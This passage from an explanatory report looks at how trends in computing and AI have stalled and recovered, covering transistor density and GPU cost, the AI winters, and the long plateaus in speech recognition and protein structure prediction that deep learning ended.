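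There was no such gap elsewhere. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for companies including Nvidia and Apple, began volume production of a process with similar density in 2018. Treating Intel as a stand-in for the industry had made sense for decades, but anyone who still did so would have mistaken one firm's trouble for a limit of the technology. The density waves that Burg and Ausubel found also come from Intel chips alone.

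The other stall affected the whole industry. Chips keep the data they need most urgently in static memory, which usually takes six transistors to store one bit. These are the areas of TSMC's smallest memory cells:

| Process | Volume production | Cell area (square micrometres) | Cells per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 2018 | 0.027 | 37 million |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 0.021 | 48 million |
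| 3 nm, first version | 2022 | 0.0199 | 50 million |
| 3 nm, second version | 2023 | 0.021 | 48 million |
| 2 nm | 2025 | about 0.0175 | 57 million |

The memory cell stopped shrinking for about five years, while the transistors used for calculation kept getting smaller. It began shrinking again when TSMC changed the shape of the transistor, which fits Sahal's idea that progress resumes with a new basic design. The total gain since 2020 was about 20 percent, or a quarter of a doubling. Meanwhile, designers have worked around the problem by stacking extra memory on top of the processor.

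Overall transistor density was growing slowly at the end of 2025. TSMC says its 2 nm process, which entered volume production in the fourth quarter of that year, fits about 15 percent more transistors into the same area than the 3 nm process of two years earlier, for a chip with a typical mix of parts. At that rate density would take almost ten years to double, compared with about two years under Moore's law. One generation is weak evidence for a trend, especially a generation that introduced a new kind of transistor.

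### What AI buyers get for a dollar

Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of small cores, first developed for video games. AI computation is mostly multiplying big tables of numbers, which is easy to divide among the cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. The chips' peak speed at 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that is good enough for most AI, doubled every 1.43 years. Launch prices rose 14.8 percent a year, so performance per dollar grew more slowly, by 40.8 percent a year, but still doubled about every two years.

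Part of this growth came from one-time gains. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and circuits specialised for AI, called tensor cores, in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Without that tenfold gain, growth over the 18 years would have been roughly 24 percent a year, a doubling about every three years. A forecast of 40 percent a year therefore assumes that chipmakers will find more gains of this kind, which they may well do.

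In the same data, the speed of Nvidia's best GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need, has fallen since 2022. It fell because Nvidia chose to devote its transistors to AI. Physical limits were not the cause, since the best GPU from Nvidia's rival AMD was about 63 times as fast at 64-bit work in 2025.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, measures performance per dollar, which is closer to what buyers experience. It divides the total performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by total inflation-adjusted spending on them. It calculates performance by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a switch to lower precision does not by itself count as progress. Performance per dollar grew by an average of 49 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, a figure Epoch AI (2026) still gave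 in November 2026. But growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year.

A recent pause had an ordinary cause. Until mid-2024, buyers spent most of their money on a single Nvidia generation, the H100 and its variants, whose price hardly fell. Then they moved to the next generation, Blackwell. Extending the 6 percent rate from the second quarter of 2024 would have predicted less than half the actual figure for the end of 2025. Extending the doubling that followed would also be a mistake, for the same reason that the rebound in solar prices was a poor guide. When a measure changes with each product generation, a rate means little unless it covers at least one full cycle.

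### Predictions that Moore's law was ending

The chip industry used to publish a joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Its last edition, in 2016, forecast that transistors would stop shrinking after 2021 because further shrinking would no longer be economical. But TSMC began volume production at 3 nm in 2022 and at 2 nm in 2025. The forecast was still partly right, because much of the later gain came from reshaping transistors and packing them closer together. Earlier editions had predicted smaller transistors too early, and the roadmap postponed its projected dimensions by about three years in 2008 and about five in 2011.

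In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, considered Moore's law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, disagreed, according to doc.surf's *Moore's law*. Each had a commercial interest in his position, since Huang was defending the price of new graphics cards and Gelsinger was raising money for factories. They were also talking about different quantities. Huang meant that customers could no longer expect twice the performance for the same price, but transistor counts, the usual measure of Moore's law, were still rising.

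He had a reasonable argument about cost. At a 2023 conference, Google engineer Milind Shah presented estimates that the cost per transistor stopped falling with the 28 nm process, around 2012. Intel had said for years that its own cost per transistor was still falling, and outsiders cannot easily check either claim because manufacturing costs are secret. If Shah is right, Moore's law in its 1965 form ended more than a decade ago, because Moore was originally describing the number of components per chip at which each component cost least.

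Predictions that Moore's law would end have a mixed record, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. "Moore's law" can mean transistors per chip, transistors per square millimetre, cost per transistor or faster computers, and improvements in these stopped or slowed at different times. Forecasts about one named quantity have generally been easier to judge, and the forecast about clock speed was among the best.

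### What a forecaster could have known in 2006

In 2006, a forecaster with only the clock-speed data would have seen two or three flat years. About 4 percent of the stalls in the previous section's engineering records ended in any given year, which would have suggested roughly even odds of a recovery by 2026. The physical argument justified much more confidence that clock speeds would stay flat. Horowitz and colleagues had already explained in print that the threshold voltage could not keep falling, that the supply voltage had nearly stopped falling with it, and that power was now the main problem in chip design. They also described parallel hardware as a way around this problem, so there was already reason to think that total computing power could keep growing.

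The date of the plateau was harder to predict from physics. As Horowitz and colleagues mention, Dennard pointed out in 1974 that not all the voltages could keep shrinking. The limit did not matter for about thirty years, because threshold voltages started so far above it. A forecaster who heard the argument in 1985 and predicted an imminent plateau would have been wrong for two decades. The argument became useful for timing the plateau only once engineers could measure leakage as a share of a chip's power.

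Even experts who understood the plateau had trouble predicting what came next. In a 2011 book, the National Research Council expected multicore chips to run into their own power limits within a few years. The National Academies, which published the book, warned that it would be "game over" for growth in computing performance unless parallel programming became widespread. Much ordinary software never became parallel. Growth continued because AI, a parallel task, became important enough to pay for specialised chips, which the council had named as a promising approach. The 130-watt ceiling turned out to apply mainly to chips cooled by ordinary fans. Nvidia's best data-centre GPU used 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 in 2025, because its owners were willing to pay for the electricity and cooling.

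### The case that progress really did slow

It is possible to accept all of this and still think that the continued growth flatters the industry. For a start, parallel hardware is a poor substitute in much of computing. Nintil's *Progress in semiconductors, or Moore's law is not dead yet* presents the argument with the example of web browsers, whose main components have largely run on a single thread. Adding cores does not make such a program faster. Amdahl's law gives the general limit. If a share p of a program can run in parallel on n cores, the program speeds up by a factor of

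1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90 percent of a program's work can run in parallel, 16 cores make it 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Users of such a program saw computing plateau when single-thread performance did, while people who train AI models were hardly affected. The two groups could reach opposite conclusions about whether the industry's progress had slowed, and both would be right about their own work.

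Sustaining the growth in transistor counts took more and more researchers and money. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) reports that the growth rate stayed near 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, but that sustaining it in 2014 took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell by almost 7 percent a year. Taken literally, this measure implies that a research workforce of the 1971 size would have achieved growth of only about 2 percent a year in 2014, which would double transistor counts about every 36 years. That is surely too pessimistic, because a large workforce duplicates some work and a small team would pick the best ideas first. The cost of a leading factory also rose, from around $1 billion in the mid-1990s to around $20 billion by the early 2020s.

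The growth in transistor counts is real, but steady growth can depend on an input that has to keep growing. If the input's growth slows, the output's growth may slow too, even when no physical limit is near. Chip companies could afford 18 times as many researchers because their market grew so much.

AI computing now depends on spending in a similar way. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, a factor of 16, while performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5. If buyers held their spending constant, the computing power they bought each year would grow only as fast as performance per dollar. Transistors are also not always the scarce part. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) identified advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in AI-chip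 production in 2025.

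## The AI winters, when funding collapsed

Chip progress has depended on steadily rising investment, but investment in AI research has twice fallen, in periods that researchers call AI winters. The usual dates are 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993, though historians dispute both. Funding cuts are easy to see, and observers tend to take them as evidence that the technology has stopped improving.

### The ALPAC report on machine translation

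In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating a few selected Russian sentences into English. US agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency, then paid for about a decade of research, and in October 1963 they asked for an assessment. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) treated translation as a service the government buys and compared machines with human translators on quality, speed and cost.

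People who read raw machine translations of Russian physics papers took 21 percent longer than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Even after an editor corrected the machine's output, readers were 11 percent slower and their comprehension was 13 percent lower. The air force's machine system took 109 days to process an average document, including editing, while a government service with human translators guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. That service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them a month, so there was no shortage of translators for machines to relieve. ALPAC concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect".

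The committee also reprinted sentences from the 1954 demonstration and remarked that they read better than the machine translations of ten years later. But the apparent decline came from a harder test. As Hutchins (1996) argues in *ALPAC*, the 1954 system handled only a restricted set of sentences, while the later ones had to translate whatever text they received.

ALPAC estimated that the government spent $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer, because ALPAC's total included computer equipment and other items. After ALPAC's report, substantial US funding stopped for about twenty years, though the report was not the only cause. Georgetown's project had received no money since 1963. Projects at two other universities continued into the 1970s.

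The committee was right about the near future. In the late 1980s, however, IBM researchers began to get good results by training programs on large collections of translated text instead of writing grammatical rules, and in 2006 Google launched a free translation service that used this approach. The plateau was a lasting slowdown for anyone planning ten years ahead in 1966, but it ended after researchers changed methods.

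### Perceptrons and the limits of one layer

A neural network consists of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, built in the late 1950s with US military money, had a 400-pixel camera, 512 weights and eight outputs. Training raised or lowered the weights until the outputs matched the examples.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with only one layer of adjustable weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. The standard illustration is a unit that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Such a unit switches on when

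w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

where each input x is 0 or 1, the w's are weights and θ is a threshold. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. But then their sum exceeds θ too, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. No amount of training can fix this.

A network with a second layer can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. But researchers had no widely known way to train the units in the middle. *Perceptrons* was a mathematical argument about one design, but mainstream AI dropped neural networks more or less entirely. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* quotes a 1983 textbook that dismissed attempts to learn from random networks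 because "none of them have met with any degree of success". *Perceptrons* was probably not the only reason, since Rosenblatt had died by the mid-1970s and the leaders of the field favoured programs that manipulate symbols according to rules of logic.

### What Lighthill argued

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for advice on AI as a whole. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains no new measurements. Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that he identified with building robots. He found respectable if disappointing progress in the first two and very little in the bridge, which was supposed to make AI a single subject.

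His main technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at every step, a six-step plan has a million possible versions and a twelve-step plan has a trillion. This growth quickly cancels the benefit of a faster computer. He thought programs worked only when people supplied a lot of detailed knowledge about a narrow subject.

Researchers' own forecasts made this case easier to argue. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that in "much less than 25 years" machines could replace "any and all human functions in organizations". Two years earlier, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Lighthill found that the best chess programs of 1972 played at the level of English county club players. Yet scientists were still writing to him that the 1980s might bring "an all-purpose intelligence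 on a human-scale knowledge base".

Researchers replied at once. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, whose comments appeared in the same volume, wrote that the bridge was really basic research into intelligence, with its own aims. John McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”* pointed out that Lighthill cited no specific papers. The Royal Society (2025), citing the historian Jon Agar, notes that Lighthill received "quite a strong steer" about what to find. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* states that the report's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh.

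Still, Lighthill's forecasts were better than those of the people he criticised. He expected AI to split over 25 years into specialities tied to their applications, and thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that learn from a large body of knowledge before 2000. Both forecasts were roughly right. He was wrong about handwriting recognition, which he considered "completely out of reach". In 1996, within his 25 years, the manufacturer NCR equipped its cheque-reading machines with a neural network that read handwritten digits.

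### How deep the first winter was

In Britain, the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade, until a 1982 review led to new funding. It is less clear whether American funding collapsed. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was the main funder of American AI, and Congress restricted the department to research with a direct military use. *Technology's Stories* reports that DARPA "sobered up" and began to cut AI funding when researchers' promises failed. But according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA's money for the three main university laboratories "did not cease or even diminish much", although the laboratories had to write more reports and show more practical results.

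The historian Thomas Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, doubts that there was a general winter in the 1970s. He counted members of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew about 19 percent a year before the Lighthill report and 23 percent a year after it. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978.

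A membership count measures interest, so it cannot settle a dispute about funding, but it does make it hard to argue that the field shrank. A few prominent laboratories had a bad decade, and the history of the field reflects their experience because their researchers later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs.

### Expert systems, Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation

The next boom followed Lighthill's advice, in a way, since it relied on human knowledge of narrow subjects. To build an expert system, an engineer interviewed a specialist and wrote down the specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. A program called an inference engine applied the rules to test cases, and the engineer corrected the rules that led to mistakes. The best-known example, XCON, worked out which parts a customer's computer order required. Its first version had 480 rules. Its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation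 (DEC), credited XCON and a related system with saving more than $40 million a year.

In 1982 Japan began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government programme to build computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. Other governments feared falling behind. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes, and in 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included a self-driving vehicle.

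At a conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which, within five years, DARPA's autonomous vehicles would fail, Japan would give up, every start-up would close and nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. As a forecast, it was too bleak in places but much better than most others of its day. DARPA dropped the vehicle at the end of 1987. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* quotes a July 1990 Wall Street Journal headline about the AI industry that included the words "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks".

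The hardware companies failed first. Most American AI programs were written in Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers, so two companies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sold expensive workstations with processors designed for it. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, because general-purpose workstations could by then run Lisp well enough for much less money. Of the two companies, Lisp Machines went bankrupt that year and Symbolics in 1993. Sales of Lisp machines fell largely because of progress in computing, although the fall looked like a decline in AI.

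Much the same thing happened in Japan. The Fifth Generation project ran its full ten years, to 1992, and spent more than 50 billion yen. It produced parallel computers for logic programming, but ordinary processors had improved so much that few people wanted the new machines. The machines also could not hold the conversations that the project's planners had imagined.

Better hardware could not solve the problem of maintaining expert systems, because their rules went out of date whenever the product or the practice changed, and only people could rewrite them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM, and few companies could afford anything similar. Expert systems stayed in use, but writing rules by hand was never again the field's leading approach. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate of more than 12,000 systems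 in use and a North American market of about $250 million, and suppliers sold the same idea under the name "business logic".

Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* documents the second winter using combined attendance at AI conferences, which fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. The winter was not worldwide, since South Korean funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Some of the decline was also a change of name, because researchers who worked on neural networks or statistical methods increasingly called their field machine learning or pattern recognition, partly because "artificial intelligence" had become an embarrassment. A count of books or grants that mention AI would therefore miss much of the work that later revived the field.

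### What kept improving

Chess ratings are a technical measure that runs through both winters. They are based on players' results, and someone rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent against them. These are approximate ratings for leading programs, with the first four on the US scale and the last estimated from a match.

| Year | Program | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
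| 1967 | Mac Hack VI | 1,500 |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2,000 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,250 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2,550 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2,800 |

Chess programs gained about 45 rating points a year between 1967 and 1978 and about 55 a year over the next decade, with no sign of an AI winter. Gains slowed to closer to 30 points a year from 1988 to 1997, but in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

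The combinatorial explosion was real, but Lighthill's argument falls short because exponential growth in computing was enough to produce steady progress anyway. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. The usual search method skips lines that cannot affect the result, which cuts the number of moves it has to examine to roughly the square root of 35, or about six. Looking one turn further ahead therefore takes about six times as much computing. In experiments with Belle around 1980, each extra turn was worth roughly 200 points, so a doubling of computing power was worth about 77. If computing power doubled every two years, as transistor counts did, programs would gain almost 40 points a year without any new ideas. Better programs and special-purpose chips accounted for the rest of the rise.

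Neural networks also advanced during the winters. Paul Werbos's 1974 doctoral thesis described a way to train the middle layers, but it attracted little notice. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated the method, backpropagation, in *Nature*. It runs an example through the network and measures the error in the output. It then works backwards, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Finally, it adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many examples, the middle layers learn features that nobody programmed.

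A conference on neural networks began in 1987, the year the Lisp machine market collapsed, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the main American AI conference. It grew slowly at first. Backpropagation needed a lot of data and computing power, and Communications of the ACM describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s, despite successes such as the cheque reader. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, trained on graphics chips, easily won an image-recognition competition.

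Capability progressed differently across areas of AI. Chess programs improved steadily, while neural networks improved in laboratories but did little outside them for 25 years. Expert systems reached a limit they never got past. Someone who had followed only one of these areas would have confidently misjudged AI progress as a whole.

### Forecasts from 1975 and 1990

A forecaster who relied on British funding in 1975 would have predicted that AI would decline permanently, but within ten years the field had more money than ever before. The same method would have worked better for a while in 1990. Conference attendance kept falling for most of that decade, so the forecast would have been useful to a student deciding whether to enter the field. But a forecaster using this method would have had no indication that neural networks would become the basis of a far larger industry.

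Chess ratings were a more accurate guide to progress in chess. Few rated games were available in 1975, but by 1978 a straight line through the first two figures in the table would have predicted a computer champion in the mid-1990s. In 1990, a line from the 1967 rating to the 1988 rating would have predicted one in about 1993, four years too early. American ratings ran somewhat higher than international ones, so the remaining gap was larger than it looked. These trends would not have helped to forecast progress in translation or medical diagnosis, because searching through moves is of little use for either.

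Computing power was the most reliable of the three series. Gordon Moore's two-year doubling time, published in 1975, held through both winters, and the number of transistors on a chip grew about 2,000-fold between 1990 and 2012. This trend would have been the most useful to a long-range forecaster, but only when combined with a judgement about which methods would benefit. Faster computers made chess programs stronger and larger neural networks trainable, but they did almost nothing for expert systems, which were limited by a shortage of people to write and maintain rules. A forecaster in 1990 needed to ask which methods would improve if computing became a thousand times cheaper. Backpropagation, already published, was one candidate, but even a forecaster who picked it would have had no good way to tell whether it would succeed in 2000 or 2020.

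### How a financial contraction could become a technical one

Companies now build the largest AI models with their own and their investors' money, so another winter might begin with a fall in share prices. Share prices affect AI research less directly than grants did in 1973, because a company whose shares fall still has its computers and researchers.

A fall could still affect the technology by making it more expensive to raise money. If lenders and shareholders became unwilling to pay for new computers, companies would have to order fewer chips.

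A cut in AI spending would slow the growth of computing power before stopping it. If spending stayed level, the computing power that companies buy each year would still grow as chips improved, though much more slowly than in recent years. Progress in capabilities would probably slow later still, because computers ordered before a cut would keep arriving and researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. Chip orders and spending plans are therefore a better early sign of a technical slowdown than share prices.

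## Speech recognition and protein structure prediction, where long stalls ended

Researchers in two areas of AI have run much the same test for decades, so their results show a stall more directly than funding does. Telephone call transcription and protein structure prediction both improved quickly in the 1990s, then made little progress for much of the 2000s. Deep neural networks, which have many layers of adjustable weights, transformed both fields in the 2010s.

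### Word error rate and the Switchboard test

To score a speech recogniser, testers compare its output with a careful human transcript. They count the words it got wrong (substitutions, S), the words it left out (deletions, D) and the words it added (insertions, I), and divide by the number of words in the transcript, N:

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone said "we drove up to the lake on Sunday" and the machine wrote "we drove up the late on a Sunday". It left out "to", replaced "lake" with "late" and added "a". Three mistakes in eight words give an error rate of 37.5 percent. Every mistake counts the same, so leaving out "the" raises the rate as much as leaving out "not".

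The best-known test material is Switchboard, a collection of about 2,430 telephone conversations between more than 500 American speakers. According to *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010), Texas Instruments recorded it with funding from the US defence research agency. The speakers were strangers discussing a set topic. A companion test, CallHome, is harder for machines. It uses calls between friends and relatives, who interrupt each other and change the subject more often.

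*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives the Switchboard results up to 2015. The last row comes from *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016).

| Year | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
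| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% |

The figures for 1995 and 2004 come from different recordings than the other three, so the comparison is rough. Errors fell by about 15 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, and by about 6 percent a year from 2000 to 2004.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the main public evaluations. Its *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests on telephone speech from 2002 to 2004, but only tests on meetings from 2005 to 2009, so the evidence for a plateau in those later years is mostly retrospective. Saon and colleagues describe the 2004 system as the height of the older technology, but errors may have fallen slightly afterwards without a public evaluation to measure the change.

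### How deep networks ended the speech stall

Speech recognisers of that period cut a recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long. An acoustic model estimated which speech sound each slice contained, a language model estimated which words were likely to follow one another, and a search program looked for the sentence that best fit both models' estimates. For decades, the acoustic model described each sound with a mixture of bell curves.

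Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the bell curves with a deep network. Under the same conditions, on one set of telephone calls, this cut the error rate by a third, from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. Anyone waiting for a new record could easily have missed this, because 18.5 percent looks worse than the 15.2 percent of 2004. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2011 test used different calls and a basic set-up that processed each recording once and did not adapt to the speaker. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly reported that deep networks had beaten the older method on several speech tasks. By 2015, according to Saon and colleagues, many groups could easily reach 12 to 14 percent on Switchboard with much simpler systems than the one that had won in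 2004.

The stall ended without more training data. One network in Saon and colleagues' comparison reached a word error rate of 10.4 percent with an acoustic model trained only on Switchboard recordings from the early 1990s. Extra data helped later, when IBM trained its 8.0 percent system on 1,975 hours of speech instead of 262, although Saon and colleagues attributed more of the improvement to better language models.

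The older method also had trouble using the available data. When IBM's researchers used bell curves, they saw no benefit from dividing speech into more than about 10,000 categories of sound, because each category needed its own data. A network shares what it learns across categories, and theirs kept improving up to 32,000 categories. Computing power also matters, because large networks take a lot of it to train. If computing power grew in line with transistor counts, it rose about elevenfold between 2004 and 2011. The results don't show how much earlier the same networks would have worked on slower machines.

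### The dispute over human parity

In 2015 Saon and colleagues extrapolated from past results and predicted that machines could match human accuracy on Switchboard "within the next decade". They thought this would probably take several orders of magnitude more training data. Seventeen months later, Microsoft announced that it had reached human parity. Its system had a word error rate of 5.8 percent on Switchboard and 11.0 percent on CallHome, compared with 5.9 and 11.3 percent for professional transcribers.

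The announcement came so soon partly because the figure for human error had changed. Saon and colleagues had used an older estimate that people get about 4 percent of words wrong. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) describes how Microsoft and IBM measured human error. Microsoft put the recordings through its regular weekly transcription work, in which one person typed a transcript and another corrected it. IBM then ran its own test with three transcribers who knew they were part of an experiment. A senior colleague checked their work, and IBM used the best of the three results. Its transcribers got only 6.8 percent of words wrong on CallHome, and they beat IBM's own system by 0.4 percentage points on Switchboard and 3.5 on CallHome. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) concluded that parity was within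 reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

The best published Switchboard result by 2022 was 4.3 percent, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), which also notes that some test speakers appear in the training data. By the original 4 percent standard, the 2015 forecast was therefore about right, and Microsoft's claim was early.

None of this affects the shape of the trend. If 15.2 percent was still roughly the best result in 2010, errors fell by about 15 percent a year over the next six years, the same rate as in the late 1990s, so the plateau was a pause. The slower rate of 2000 to 2004 would have been an even better guide for a long-range forecaster. Extending it from 2004 gives 7.9 percent for 2015, almost exactly the actual figure. The match is partly luck, but an average over both stall and rebound is often safer than either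 alone, as it was for solar prices.

### CASP and its score

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need to know the shape to understand what the protein does. Reading the amino acid sequence is cheap, but finding the shape by experiment can take years, so researchers have tried for half a century to compute the shape from the sequence.

In the early 1990s some teams reported successes on proteins whose structures they already knew. To get a fairer test, John Moult and others started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994. Every two years, laboratories provide proteins whose structures they have not yet published. The organisers release only the sequences, and teams usually have three weeks to submit models. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures without knowing which team made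 each model.

The main score is the global distance test, or GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the model over the real structure and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages. As a rough guide, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), a score of 20 is close to random, 50 means that the overall shape is right, and above 95 a model is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

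Many proteins have a relative of known structure that a team can use as a template. The hardest targets have no detectable relative of this kind, and CASP calls predicting their structures "free modelling".

### The flat years in protein prediction

Predictions for the hardest targets were essentially random in 1994 and a little better in 1996. Progress continued until 2002, mostly because better search tools could find more distantly related proteins to use as templates. Lupas and colleagues write that progress then largely stalled until 2016, and that some researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem.

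The contest's organisers were less gloomy at the time. Their overview of the 2006 round, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, acknowledged that changes from one round to the next were often modest, but called the cumulative progress "very impressive". After the 2012 round, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2014) still saw "steady progress", once they allowed for the growing share of irregular and complicated targets. On their account, part of the plateau was a measurement artifact, because the proteins had become harder. CASP always faces this problem because it needs new proteins for each round. But later results suggest that much of the stall was real, since scores rose sharply between 2014 and 2018 while target difficulty barely changed.

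Progress stalled even more clearly on a second measure, the precision of contact predictions. Contacts are pairs of amino acids that lie far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein. With enough correct contacts, a program can work out the protein's shape. Assessors took each team's most confident predictions, one for every five amino acids in the protein, and calculated the share that were right. That share stayed at around 20 percent from 2000 until 2014, or about 4 correct pairs out of 20 for a protein of 100 amino acids.

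### Co-evolution and AlphaFold

The idea behind contact prediction was sound from the start. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often survives only when a mutation in the other compensates for it, so over millions of years the two positions change together. A program can line up the sequences of hundreds of related proteins and look for such pairs.

The early programs examined one pair of residues at a time, so they systematically mistook indirect links for direct ones. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even when they are far apart. From around 2010, researchers published methods that separate the two kinds of link by analysing all pairs at once. These methods need many related sequences, and no one entered them in the 2012 contest, probably because none of the 114 targets had enough, according to *Evaluation of residue-residue contact prediction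 in CASP10*.

| Round | Contact precision | Best scores on the hardest targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2012 | About 20% | Little change after 2002 |
| 2014 | Slightly higher | A few outstanding models |
| 2016 | 47% | About 40 |
| 2018 | 70% | Over 60 |
| 2020 | No further gain | About 85 |

The statistical methods accounted for most of the gain in 2016. The next gain came from deep networks, which treated the table of all possible contacts as an image. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) reports that several groups reached similar precision in 2018. The networks could also predict distances, which give more information about a shape than a list of contacts does. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, made the best use of these distances. Its program AlphaFold converted them into a score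 for any possible shape, then adjusted the chain to improve that score. AlphaFold finished first overall but produced the best model for only about a third of the targets.

For the 2020 contest, DeepMind built AlphaFold2, which uses a single network to go from the sequences to the positions of the atoms, so developers could tune every part of it to improve the final structure. Its median score was 92.4. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next best models scored below 60. During the contest, one assessor remarked that the unnamed team had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues could check, because they had failed for almost a decade to work out one protein's structure from their own X-ray data. Starting from AlphaFold2's model, they solved it readily.

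In their overview of CASP14, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) consider structure prediction solved for single proteins that fold into a stable shape. Progress extended beyond one company. *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* found that the second-best method of 2020 beat the best one of 2018.

### Growing inputs as a sign of recovery

Inputs kept growing through both stalls. Computers became faster, and speech researchers collected thousands of conversations. Biologists published huge numbers of protein sequences and solved many of the structures that the networks later learned from. *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* puts the training set of the first AlphaFold at roughly 29,000 proteins. This growth fits Leicht's argument that resources pile up during a flat stretch and make progress faster when a new method arrives. Scores on the hardest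 proteins rose more in four years than in the previous fourteen.

Growing inputs are a weak guide to when a stall will end, though. Someone who expected contact prediction to recover at the next CASP because sequence data was growing would have been wrong six times in a row, from 2002 to 2012. Expert systems and clock speeds also stayed stuck while computing power and transistor counts, respectively, grew rapidly. A growing input can help end a stall only if the field's current methods, or some new method, can use it.

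It is hard to say how much each input contributed. In 2016 and 2018, models were clearly better for proteins with many known relatives, so the sequence data was essential. AlphaFold2's accuracy in the 2020 contest no longer depended on the number of relatives, which suggests the method produced the last jump. It is unclear whether DeepMind also needed more computing power than a university could afford. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the other teams together probably had far more computers and staff than DeepMind, but these were spread across many competing groups.

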